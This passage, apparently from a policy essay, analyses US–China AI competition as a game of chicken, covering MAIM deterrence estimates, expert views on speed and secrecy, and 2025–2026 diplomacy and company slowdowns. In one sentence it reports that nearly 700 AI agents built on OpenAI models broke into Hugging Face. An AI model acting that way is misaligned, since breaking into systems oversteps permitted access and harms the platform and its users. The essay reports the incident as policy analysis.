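| Threats by nuclear states | 20% | 8% | 34% |
| The side with the smaller arsenal | 14% | 6% | 36% |

The last column matters most to anyone deciding whether to encourage MAIM. If the record of nuclear states' threats is the right guide, a confrontation in which both sides hold firm is twice as likely as it is under Delaney's numbers.

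These base rates may be too low. By the last step, China's attacks have already caused a delay, whereas many of the threats in Sechser's data came before any use of force. Delaney also notes that Washington could say it was slowing down because of its own safety worries, which would make the retreat much less humiliating. But an attack on American soil could anger the public and make a retreat harder. A figure between 20 and 60 percent seems reasonable, which puts the overall result between 8 and 25 percent.

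Changing the last step should also change the one before it, because China is less likely to attack if it expects Washington to fight back. If that cut the chance of an attack from 60 to 30 percent, and Washington backed down 20 percent of the time, the result would be about 4 percent.

On Delaney's numbers, the chance of slowing AI by at least six months is 42 percent, whether or not Washington backs down, because the second step already includes a six-month delay. Delaney gives that chance as 25 percent. The calculation also leaves out the outcome Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want, in which the threat works and China never has to attack.

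### Speed, secrecy and restraint

Delaney's first step depends on what leaders believe about a technology that nobody has built yet. Fearon, who developed the theory of audience costs, argues that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. The attacker could never properly test a strike meant to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons, and the rival could disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. He concludes that the advantage of developing such AI first does not justify an intense arms race or a preventive attack, and he worries more about AI helping terrorists make weapons.

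If leaders accepted this, they would fear losing the race much less, and Delaney's 70 percent would be too high. But they might not accept it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that a government could attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible.

Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments cannot tell how much progress their rivals have made. She argues that faster development would be safer if rivals could follow it through published test results and the scale of computing. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, which she attributes to uncertainty.

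The Cuban missile crisis only partly supports the case for openness about weapons. Gilpatric's speech had reduced the uncertainty about missiles a year earlier, and it may have helped to provoke the crisis. In Abbink, Dong and Huang's experiment, deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's weapons. Openness may reassure rivals who are equally matched but alarm one who is behind.

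Brundage thinks speed is the problem. He points out that companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate before people can intervene.

Whether speed helps depends on how much it raises the annual risk of war. If a slow race carried a 1 percent risk each year for 20 years, the total risk would be about 18 percent. A five-year race would be safer only if its annual risk stayed below about 4 percent. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, little of the ambiguous period is left to shorten.

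Mazarr expects AI to advance in many uneven steps, none giving either country a decisive lead. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States improve its intelligence gathering, keep investing to avoid falling behind, and protect its infrastructure. The promise would be easy to break, and China could see the continued investment as racing. Protecting infrastructure is the more reliable part of the plan, because a well-defended data centre is a less attractive target even if neither side trusts the other. But it would also weaken MAIM, which works better when data centres are easy to sabotage.

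### What the two countries did in 2025 and 2026

The trade war of 2025 looked more like an acute standoff than anything in the AI race has. In April President Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China responded with tariffs of 125 percent and limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and weapons. Both countries cut their tariffs in May. In the autumn Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. After talks in Kuala Lumpur, Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October and suspended the newest measures for a year.

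Both sides swerved and reached a compromise. Each could see the other's measures, which did immediate harm and which the two presidents could lift. But neither side agreed to slow its development of AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, in September 2026 the two sides extended the truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by two months. They were still discussing American shortages of rare earths, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

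Some AI companies promised restraint and later qualified it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In terms of chicken, Anthropic withdrew a promise to swerve alone and kept a conditional one. Brundage had pointed out in September 2025 that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if others relaxed theirs.

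In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. This offer was also conditional, since Amodei wrote that any slowdown would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Such a vague condition gives Beijing little reason to respond, especially when the people making the offer also want tighter chip controls to widen the lead.

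Trump held firm in public. When asked whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary and nobody could enforce it, so it did not amount to a swerve or an offer to China.

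Meanwhile, his officials met Chinese officials for the two governments' first AI dialogue, held during trade talks that month, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Unlike the 1963 hotline, which followed the Cuban crisis, this agreement followed smaller scares, including one in which nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries must first make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to share. The channel could prevent a misperception, but neither side made a concession to get it.

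On 16 November Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. The new agreement directly addresses Brundage's flash war, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Nobody has shown that either military stopped doing anything because of the agreement.

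The clearest swerve in AI development came from a company, Anthropic. On 30 November Amodei said that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called this "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had also recently delayed work for safety reasons. Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its competitors or China to do so, though it can resume training whenever it likes. Amodei also asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous models, a law that would bind his American competitors but not Chinese ones.

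Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at six to seven months. The United States could lose less of its lead than that. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American models and methods, so a general American slowdown would probably slow Chinese companies too. This differs from chicken, where one driver's swerve doesn't slow the other car.
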